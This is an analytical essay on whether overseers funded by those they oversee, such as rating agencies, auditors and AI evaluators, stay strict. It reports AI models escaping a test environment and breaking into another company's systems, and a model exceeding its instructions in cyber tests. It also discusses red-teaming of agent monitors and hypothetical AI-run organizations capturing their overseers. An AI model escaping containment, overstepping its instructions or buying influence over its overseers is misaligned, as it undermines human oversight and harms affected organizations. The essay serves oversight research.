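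The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It also made it harder for a bank under a serious enforcement order to escape by switching regulators.

### Large issuers and their ratings

Rating agencies provide better evidence on concentration than a single failed bank, because researchers can compare many clients. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) covers securities that private issuers sold from 2000 to 2006. A greater share of the securities in large issuers' deals received an AAA rating than in small issuers' deals. When the housing market turned down, prices of large issuers' securities fell further than those of small issuers, mainly among securities issued from 2004 to 2006.

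A follow-up paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that investors demanded higher initial yields from large issuers during those boom years, on both AAA and lower-rated tranches. Investors seem to have suspected that a large issuer's AAA rating was worth less than a small issuer's. The main weakness of this evidence is that an issuer's size is only a rough guide to its importance to a particular agency. Large issuers may also have bundled worse loans in ways that an honest agency would have missed.

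Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, came closer to measuring dependence by looking at how much business each issuer gave each agency. After adjusting for credit risk and lasting differences between issuers, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. This fits the exit condition, since complexity makes leniency harder to prove and a boom delays the defaults that would expose it. The causation might still partly run the other way, if issuers gave more work to agencies whose methods happened to suit their loans.

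### Auditors can be stricter with large clients

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000: $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. That was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion, but the account mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge of it. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year, and the amount did not trouble the partners.

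This case has become the standard example of fee dependence, but it can't show whether auditors usually favor their largest clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested this with 6,747 American companies audited by 499 local offices of the five largest accounting firms in fiscal 1996. It focused on offices because an office negotiates with the client and signs the report. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up as much as 0.2% of a firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business.

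Reynolds and Francis first examined 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow. Auditors gave 224 of them a going-concern report, a warning that the company might not survive another year. The odds of a warning were an estimated 13% higher when a client's share of its audit office's clientele was 10 percentage points higher, though the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Auditors often lose clients after issuing such a warning, so an office that depended on its large clients would be expected to give them fewer.

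They also looked at discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accounting adjustments that its circumstances don't explain and that managers may have used to shape reported profit. For the average company, these came to 8.7% of assets. For a client whose share was 10 percentage points higher, they were about 0.4 percentage points lower, which suggests that auditors gave it less freedom.

Reynolds and Francis attribute this caution to concern about reputation and lawsuits. They calculate that if General Motors shareholders sued over a 10% fall in the company's value, the claim would exceed the annual revenue of any of the five firms. The expected penalty in the exit condition therefore rises with the client's size, possibly faster than the fees at stake.

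However, the study's measure of client share is weak. Reynolds and Francis lacked data on fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales. On that scale, a client with $1 billion in sales counts only 1.5 times as much as one with $10 million. The measure therefore mostly separates offices with few listed clients from offices with many, and auditors in small offices may be cautious for other reasons. The finding on going-concern reports still held when they excluded offices with fewer than three listed clients.

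Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients. He wrote that he had found no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient. The paper didn't study consulting fees, as he acknowledged, so it offered only indirect evidence about the ban.

Later research on audit firms and offices is mixed. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting for clients that were large relative to the office. The studies of ratings and audits suggest that a large client's influence depends heavily on what the overseer would lose by being wrong. Investors can sue an auditor over a bad audit, while American rating agencies long had legal protection against suits over faulty ratings.

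### Legal limits on one payer's share

Some rules cap what an overseer may earn from one client. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) distinguishes conflicts of interest that an agency must manage from those it must avoid. An agency may accept ordinary payment from issuers if it manages and discloses the conflict. But under Rule 17g-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it may not issue or maintain a rating requested by anyone who supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last fiscal year.

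An international ethics code adopted by many countries limits how much audit firms can depend on one client for fees. If a public interest entity, such as a listed company or bank, supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for five years in a row, the firm must stop auditing it unless there is a compelling public interest in continuing, according to the *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024) from South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA. The English accountants' institute, ICAEW, also has an explicit 15% threshold and mandatory fee disclosure, according to its *Fees charged to audit clients*.

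There is little evidence for either number. None of these studies of ratings and audits identifies a share at which bias begins, and Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were more cautious when the share was higher. The exit condition also implies that no single threshold can suit every overseer, because the right one depends on how easily the client can leave and how much the overseer would lose by being lenient. WaMu's 12–15% share would have exceeded a 10% limit but not a 15% one.

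The auditors' rule also measures dependence across the whole firm. Enron provided 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, far below the 15% limit, and a large firm is unlikely to reach it. An older Australian standard, which Reynolds and Francis describe, applied 15% as a rule of thumb to each office's fees. That would have been a better guide to the pressure on Andersen's staff in Houston.

A cap is still easy to check, and it prevents extreme dependence on one client. A 10% cap also keeps the Herfindahl index below 1,000, since the index can't exceed 100 times the largest percentage share. But three clients could together supply almost 30% of an agency's revenue.

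A 10% limit on each client's share of revenue mainly burdens small and new overseers. An agency needs at least 11 clients to keep each one below 10%, which would be difficult for an evaluator that serves only the few leading AI companies. In 2017, the ratings firm Egan-Jones sought business from a client that it knew might supply more than 10% of its revenue. It recorded the $538,000 above the limit as refundable, but the SEC still found a violation, according to SEC Actions' *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC*.

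### Payers that only look separate

These measures understate dependence when the list of payers counts companies with the same owner separately. If ten companies each supply 10% but one parent owns four of them, the parent controls 40% of the overseer's income, and the index is 2,200 instead of 1,000. The Australian standard addressed this by counting a "group of connected clients" together.

Structured products make the problem worse because a bank typically sets up a new legal entity for each deal. A rating agency could have hundreds of small issuers as clients and still depend on the few banks that arrange the deals. SEC rules partly address this by requiring each agency to give the SEC an annual list of its 20 largest issuers and subscribers, plus any underwriter that brought in at least as much revenue as the 20th client on that list. The list covers revenue from every service, so an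 agency can't make a client look smaller by charging it for advice instead of ratings. However, the agency can ask the SEC to keep the list confidential, so investors may be unable to calculate its dependence themselves.

Someone who pays nothing can also control a large share of an overseer's income. In Australia, many people run their own small pension funds, and each fund needs an auditor. One accountant or financial adviser may refer hundreds of these funds to the same auditor. No single fund supplies much of the auditor's income, but the person referring them could send them all elsewhere. Payments through a trade association or foundation can also conceal dependence if one company provides most of the money. An overseer's accounts should group payments by who can redirect them as well as by who pays.

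## Who pays for independent evaluation of AI companies

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that relied on their fees would depend on a few clients. Many evaluators rely on donations instead, but they still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models or inspect its internal safeguards.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same evaluators tend to appear in different developers' cards. Some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic,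 corporate and government sources funds outside evaluation, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain.

These figures count a short test the same as a long investigation. Developers also decide what their system cards cite, so a card may leave out an outside review that the developer disliked. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used their choices about what to cite, along with their control over access, to benefit even from alarming results.

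### Who the evaluators are

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, has worked inside two of the leading companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

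In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. The British government evaluates models through its AI Security Institute. Twelve research organizations, including METR, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published conditions for embedded work like METR's.

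The five questions about funding give different answers for three of these evaluators.

| | METR | Accenture | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount? | Donors | Anthropic and Accenture | The British government |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | Anthropic | The institute proposes tests, and the developer agrees to early access |
| Can the developer leave? | It can withdraw access | It can withdraw access and money | It can withdraw early access |
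| Does payment depend on the finding? | The developer pays no fee | Future work might | No |
| Who supplies the staff? | METR, some of whose staff have close ties to AI companies | Accenture | The government, which has recruited from AI companies |

Developers can also mostly decide whether to have an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote safety policies in which developers promise one "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible." The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts."

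### Cash, computing, access and people

METR accepts no money from AI companies. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Accenture's arrangement is closer to that of a rating agency, which is typically paid by the companies it rates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

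Company funding for evaluation may soon exceed what donors provide. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year. By comparison, *Our funding* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

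Even if all of Anthropic's money went to Accenture, it would be a tiny part of the firm's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. It would matter far more to Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluations, much as Enron mattered more to Arthur Andersen's Houston office than to the whole firm. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so a finding that leading models were unsafe could hurt its main business.

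METR does take free computing from developers. It uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew its tokens, METR could still pay salaries, but its research would be more expensive.

Access is harder to replace. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. No embedded evaluator could be fully independent operationally, since it works on the company's systems with the company's permission.

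Evaluators and developers also draw on the same small group of specialists. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, both used to work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes Guidelight and other organizations for their links to industry and to charities associated with effective altruism.

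Some overlap in staff between evaluators and AI companies is hard to avoid in a young field, and former employees may be a company's harshest critics. An evaluator who hopes to join the company later is more worrying. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction.

Government evaluators have industry ties too. The UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of its Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. That money doesn't pay for the institute's tests of Anthropic's models, but it gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

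Donations from AI company employees are less visible than company payments. Employees often own shares, so a damaging evaluation could cost them money. METR refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. Under its previous policy, described in the fundraising post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR would take such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR's brief statement of the current rule mentions only employees, although former employees and outside investors can own shares too.

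AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, says these donors want more accountability. That is plausible, since an employee who wanted a lenient auditor could give nothing. A large donor could still influence an auditor, whatever their motive.

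AVERI's other funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if insurers start requiring audits. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed its own minimum conditions for evaluators, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should recuse themselves (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*).

### METR criticizes a company it depends on

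If relying on a company for access silences evaluators, METR had good reason to keep quiet about Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had just given a METR team access to its offices. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of its August risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

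On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

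Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. Two weeks later, METR published another critical finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

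Evaluators can therefore have access to a developer's systems and still criticize it publicly. But when a developer can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it approves, so two published reviews can't show how often evaluators soften their findings or developers block publication. METR also has no fee to lose, and it can work with other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An equally critical report from Accenture would be better evidence about the effect of payment.

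A developer can also limit what evaluators learn without editing their reports. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not question the model involved in the break-in or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. An evaluator with too little access may miss a problem and honestly report that it found no evidence of one.

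Anthropic has since given up some of its control. It can't veto the embedded METR team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For the November review, METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Gyges objects to treating METR as a check on Anthropic partly because the company could still end the arrangement.

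The UK institute has also published findings that reflected badly on a developer whose cooperation it needs. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 cybersecurity test runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. The institute's report therefore exposed a weakness in its own testing.

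### Laws that let developers hire their auditors

Governments are beginning to require outside checks, but most of the laws and bills let the developer choose who does them. Several rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who chooses the overseer | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill before Congress | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result |
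| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Same bill | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Conflict-of-interest and funding disclosure rules to follow in regulations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | The developer | Independent compliance audit every year |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps the developer in court but is not a complete shield |
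| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Typically the developer, if it opted in | Certification would have protected the developer from some lawsuits |
| EU code of practice | Applies to developers that sign it | The developer | Requires qualified, independent outside evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two checks. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether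 its framework and safeguards are good enough.

The bill's explicit ban on result-based pay is in its section on compliance audits. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to a new under secretary of commerce and does not limit how much of an IVO's revenue may come from one developer. Even a fixed fee offers limited protection, as it does with rating agencies. IVOs also have more room for leniency than auditors, because whether a safeguard is adequate is more debatable than whether a company followed its own policy.

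Other parts of the bill would make leniency riskier. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report the way a bond issuer can withhold a bad rating. An IVO could lose its license if its independence is compromised or if it missed inadequate safeguards in models it verified. It would also have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

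However, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of lawsuits seems to be one reason auditors have been stricter with large clients than their fees would suggest. The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its license, so its incentive to be careful would depend largely on whether the under secretary was willing to revoke it.

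If passed, the bill would also restrict state rules on AI auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause targets statutes such as Illinois SB 315. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would also have overridden much state law. An AI company can therefore try to influence the terms of its oversight before it hires an evaluator, much as drug companies do when they negotiate the FDA's goals.

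### Whether competing verifiers would stay strict

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for "regulatory markets," in which AI developers must pay for the services of private regulators that governments license and hold to account. Legislators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and detailed rules soon go out of date. Private regulators that compete for business would have reason to find better and cheaper ways to test safety.

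Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a similar idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to earn trust and legal clarity. Fathom's Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the result to a crash test. On its page for Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Fathom has funded AVERI, which supports the kind of market Fathom recommends.

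*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, criticizes this model, arguing that an IVO has a financial reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay it. Credit ratings support that objection, since competition among agencies seems to have inflated them.

Supporters can answer that rating agencies rarely faced a regulator willing to take away their licenses. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly a government could recognize a lax verifier. Bond defaults eventually expose bad ratings, but a lax AI verifier might keep a clean record for years because catastrophes are rare. The first clear evidence of its failure could be the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Regular checks of the verifier's work could reveal the problem sooner if the regulator had enough expertise of its own.

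### Other ways to pay

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. A company could then no longer reward or punish an evaluator through its own fee. Five equal contributors would each supply 20% of the money, above the limits that apply to rating agencies and auditors. That would matter little under a compulsory levy, but if contributions were voluntary, the companies could refuse to pay for an investigation they didn't want, as accounting firms did in 2000. The companies would also keep much of their influence if they ran the fund or could still pick their evaluators.

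A regulator could assign the evaluators instead, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. The FRONTIER Act contains a possible starting point. It would let the under secretary order a licensed IVO to reproduce or validate an earlier assessment, which could serve as something like the Gujarat back-checks.

Assigning evaluators would be harder for AI than for factory emissions. Few organizations have the necessary skills, so the same evaluators would keep returning to the same companies. Developers would also have to trust valuable secrets to an evaluator they hadn't chosen, though Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluator's staff and limiting what they can take off-site. Whoever assigns the evaluators could also favor a company with political influence, or punish one that had fallen out with the government.

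The AI Frontiers essay argues for mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas a lenient verifier might lose nothing. In a post for the Institute for Law and AI, an employee of an AI insurance start-up argues that an insurer covering several AI developers might also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Similarly, a company that insures a whole street gains from every fire it prevents, while a homeowner who fireproofs one house gets no reward for protecting the neighbors.

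Insurers need to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see how companies govern their AI systems or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their clients' security. A policy limit would also weaken insurers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because an insurer that owed at most $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $50 billion one.

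Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. It could check evaluators' work whoever paid them, so it could be added to any of these arrangements. Many of the proposal's supporters work for organizations that the body would oversee or whose business would grow if audits became common, including METR, AVERI and the AI Underwriting Company. The PCAOB's history also suggests that such a body could become independent of auditors but remain exposed to political pressure. It would need its own funding, and it would have to recruit inspectors from the small group of specialists that AI companies and evaluators already compete to hire.

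## What it would mean if AI-run organizations funded their overseers

When Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, people at the company make that decision. An AI system running an organization could make the same kind of decision itself. Its payment might tempt the overseer to be lenient, as any funder's might, but it could also be a sign that the organization no longer follows human direction.

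An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make the main decisions, including those about spending, with little human review. A company doesn't qualify just because it builds AI or uses software to pay bills that people have approved.

### How close real businesses have come

The first "AI chief executives" were mostly for publicity. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon gave the title to a program in 2022, but people still made the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

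Andon Labs, a startup that studies how to control AI systems, has gone much further. It aims to build autonomous organizations "without humans in the loop," according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. In April 2026 Andon gave an AI agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Andon blamed setup costs for some of the spending and the agent's limited memory for the needless orders.

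Another Andon agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. Luna told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions, with advisers at Andon. The shop's workers are legally Andon's employees so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

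Skyfall AI has had better results. Its network of agents, Steve-001, runs three small online businesses that the company bought. One business's monthly revenue has risen 127.7%, another is 3% below where it started, and the third is too new to judge. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes two agents that kept passing the same task back and forth until the network rewrote its own rules to prevent it. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

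Many ordinary companies already give AI some control over spending. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a report that found 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. One startup offers AI "employees" with their own bank accounts and no human in the loop, according to Y Combinator's *Naive*. Companies have traditionally had different people order goods, approve the bill and send the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine these separate controls under one identity.

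These businesses are small, and people still own them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) states that under present law, legal persons keep ultimate authority over a corporation even if it has no board. None of these accounts describes an AI system choosing to fund an overseer, so the case is still hypothetical.

### Drift and its critics

An organization drifts when it gradually stops following the direction of the humans it is meant to serve. The idea comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who argue in their work on "gradual disempowerment" that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. As AI systems outperform people at more kinds of work, institutions would depend less on human workers and decision-makers, and would slowly stop serving human interests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews this work.

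An AI-run organization might begin to drift from what its owners want while pursuing a reasonable goal. Suppose the owners tell an AI system to avoid regulatory delays. The system finds that inspections go faster after the organization donates software to the inspectors, so it donates more. After several years the inspectors can't work without the donations, though no one, human or AI, planned to capture them. If the owners had ordered the donations to win favorable treatment, the inspectors would be just as dependent, but the organization would be doing what its owners wanted. Evidence that an AI-run organization has influenced its overseer is therefore not enough to show drift.

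The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the theory either require misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, or leave power with a few humans. People would still own the capital, could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would have time to respond because the loss would be gradual. It adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned system might be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

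A reply, *Also very rough response*, questions whether people with formal power would still have real power. Much of British government, for example, is carried out in the king's name, though he doesn't decide what it does. The reply assumes that AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. Jedlička objects that the theory includes feedback that worsens the loss of control but leaves out the conflict and resistance that might stop it.

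This dispute matters because how suspicious a payment should look depends partly on how common drift is. If the critics are right, drifted organizations may be rare, and most unusual payments would have some other cause.

### Why payment alone is weak evidence

Many overseers get their funding from the industry they oversee, and an AI-run company that operated a reactor or applied to sell a drug would owe the same fees as its competitors.

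Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI-run organizations have drifted. If the law makes all 1,000 pay a levy, an organization that pays it still has a 5% chance of having drifted. Overseers therefore learn nothing about drift from a payment, though they might learn something from a refusal to pay.

Now suppose that investigators find voluntary, undisclosed funding of an overseer at 40% of the drifted organizations and 2% of the sound ones. That makes 20 drifted organizations and 19 sound ones, so the chance that an organization with such payments has drifted is 20 in 39, or about 51%. In general, if b is the share of organizations that have drifted, and d and s are the shares of drifted and sound organizations with the payments, the chance is

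d × b / (d × b + s × (1 − b)).

Although a tenfold rise is large, nearly half of the organizations under suspicion would be innocent. The finding would therefore justify an investigation but not a penalty for drift.

All three inputs are invented, and no data yet fix them. The table keeps d at 40% and varies the other two.

| Share of organizations that have drifted | Chance of drift if 2% of sound ones make such payments | If 10% do | If 40% do |
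|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | 20% |

The same discovery could be strong evidence of drift or almost none. The share of sound organizations that make such payments is probably the easiest input to measure, because a survey of ordinary behavior would be enough. To estimate the other two, researchers would need to identify drifted organizations without relying on their payments. They could take a random sample of AI-run organizations, compare each one's decisions with what its owners had asked for, and only then check whom it had paid.

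### Signs that would raise suspicion

A useful sign is one that drifted organizations show much more often than sound ones. Each of these five also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it might indicate drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments no human approved | The system is choosing its overseer's funding without direction | A person set a general budget and let the system pay routine bills, or the system made a mistake |
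| Amounts above what the rules require | The excess could buy goodwill | The organization prepaid, or bought an optional service such as a faster review |
| Payments that rise around adverse findings | The system may be trying to soften a finding or prevent the next one | An overseer that bills by the hour does more work after it finds a problem |
| Several payers under hidden common control | One decision-maker can threaten much more of the overseer's income than its accounts suggest | A group set up separate companies for tax or legal reasons and didn't think to report the link |
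| Private funding that replaces public money | The overseer can no longer afford to lose the payer | The legislature cut the budget first, and the payer filled the gap |

The possibility of a mistake deserves particular weight while AI managers are as unreliable as Mona. An agent that forgets an earlier order for gloves could also pay an inspection fee twice. If it reports the second payment and asks for a refund, a mistake is more likely than an attempt to influence the overseer. Repeated errors that all favor the same overseer would be harder to excuse as mistakes.

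Investigators could check who initiated a change in payments around the time of an adverse finding. A larger bill from the overseer is ordinary, but it is unusual for the organization to offer a donation the day after it receives a draft report. If the organization's funding replaces public money, investigators could check whether the offer came before the budget cut. An offer of free services would be more suspicious if it came first and was used to argue for the cut.

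Several signs together are stronger evidence than one only if they don't share a cause. Suppose the organization in the example also shows a second sign, one that is five times as common among drifted organizations as among others. If the two signs are independent, the chance of drift rises from 51% to 84%. But one error in an agent's spending limits might lead it to make payments that are unapproved, undisclosed and too large. Counting these as three separate signs would greatly overstate the evidence of drift.

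### How AI-run payers may differ from human ones

A company run by people usually needs meetings and signatures to change its payments to an overseer. An AI system running a company could change them minutes after reading a draft finding, and reverse the change before the next quarterly accounts. People may be slow to stop it. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, most organizations said they would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if costs passed approved limits.

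AI-run organizations might also act together without a common owner or any communication. If several are run by copies of the same model, they may respond to a strict finding in the same way. Suppose four organizations each supply 10% of an overseer's income, and each has a 10% chance of leaving after a strict decision. The chance that all four leave is 0.01% if they decide independently and 10% if they always decide alike. The average loss is the same in both cases, but an overseer that could survive losing one payer might not survive losing all four. Copies with different instructions and information would probably not always decide alike, but an overseer would still need to know which models its payers use as well as who owns those payers.

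Labor is the contribution most likely to be missing from an overseer's accounts. An AI-run organization could lend its overseer thousands of agents to read filings, write tests and draft reports, much as Boeing provides engineers to do the FAA's work. Suppose an overseer has an income of $10 million and one payer supplies $1 million of it, or 10%. If that payer also donates AI labor that would cost $6 million to buy, it supplies $7 million of the overseer's $16 million in total resources, or 44%.

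The payer could withdraw this labor at once, while the overseer would need months to hire replacements. The overseer's own staff might also have lost some of their skill by then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on automation for long periods become worse at noticing its mistakes and taking over from it.

### When the overseer's tool is the model it oversees

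Donated labor creates another problem if the agents run on the same model as the organization under inspection. The overseer would then be using a model to judge its own work, or that of a closely related model.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models favor answers from their own model family. Models from four families made 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but models did judge answers from others in their family. A judge might prefer its own family simply because that family writes better answers, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family. Answers from Google's Gemma models, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three judges.

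All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Accounting for which answers people preferred did not remove the effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If familiarity is part of the cause, the bias can arise without any intent to deceive, and an overseer could introduce it by adopting a tool that works as advertised.

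The models in that study are old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer to medical questions more favorably than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding them would help little. Earlier work reviewed in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) suggests that models can recognize their own writing and that this ability contributes to the bias.

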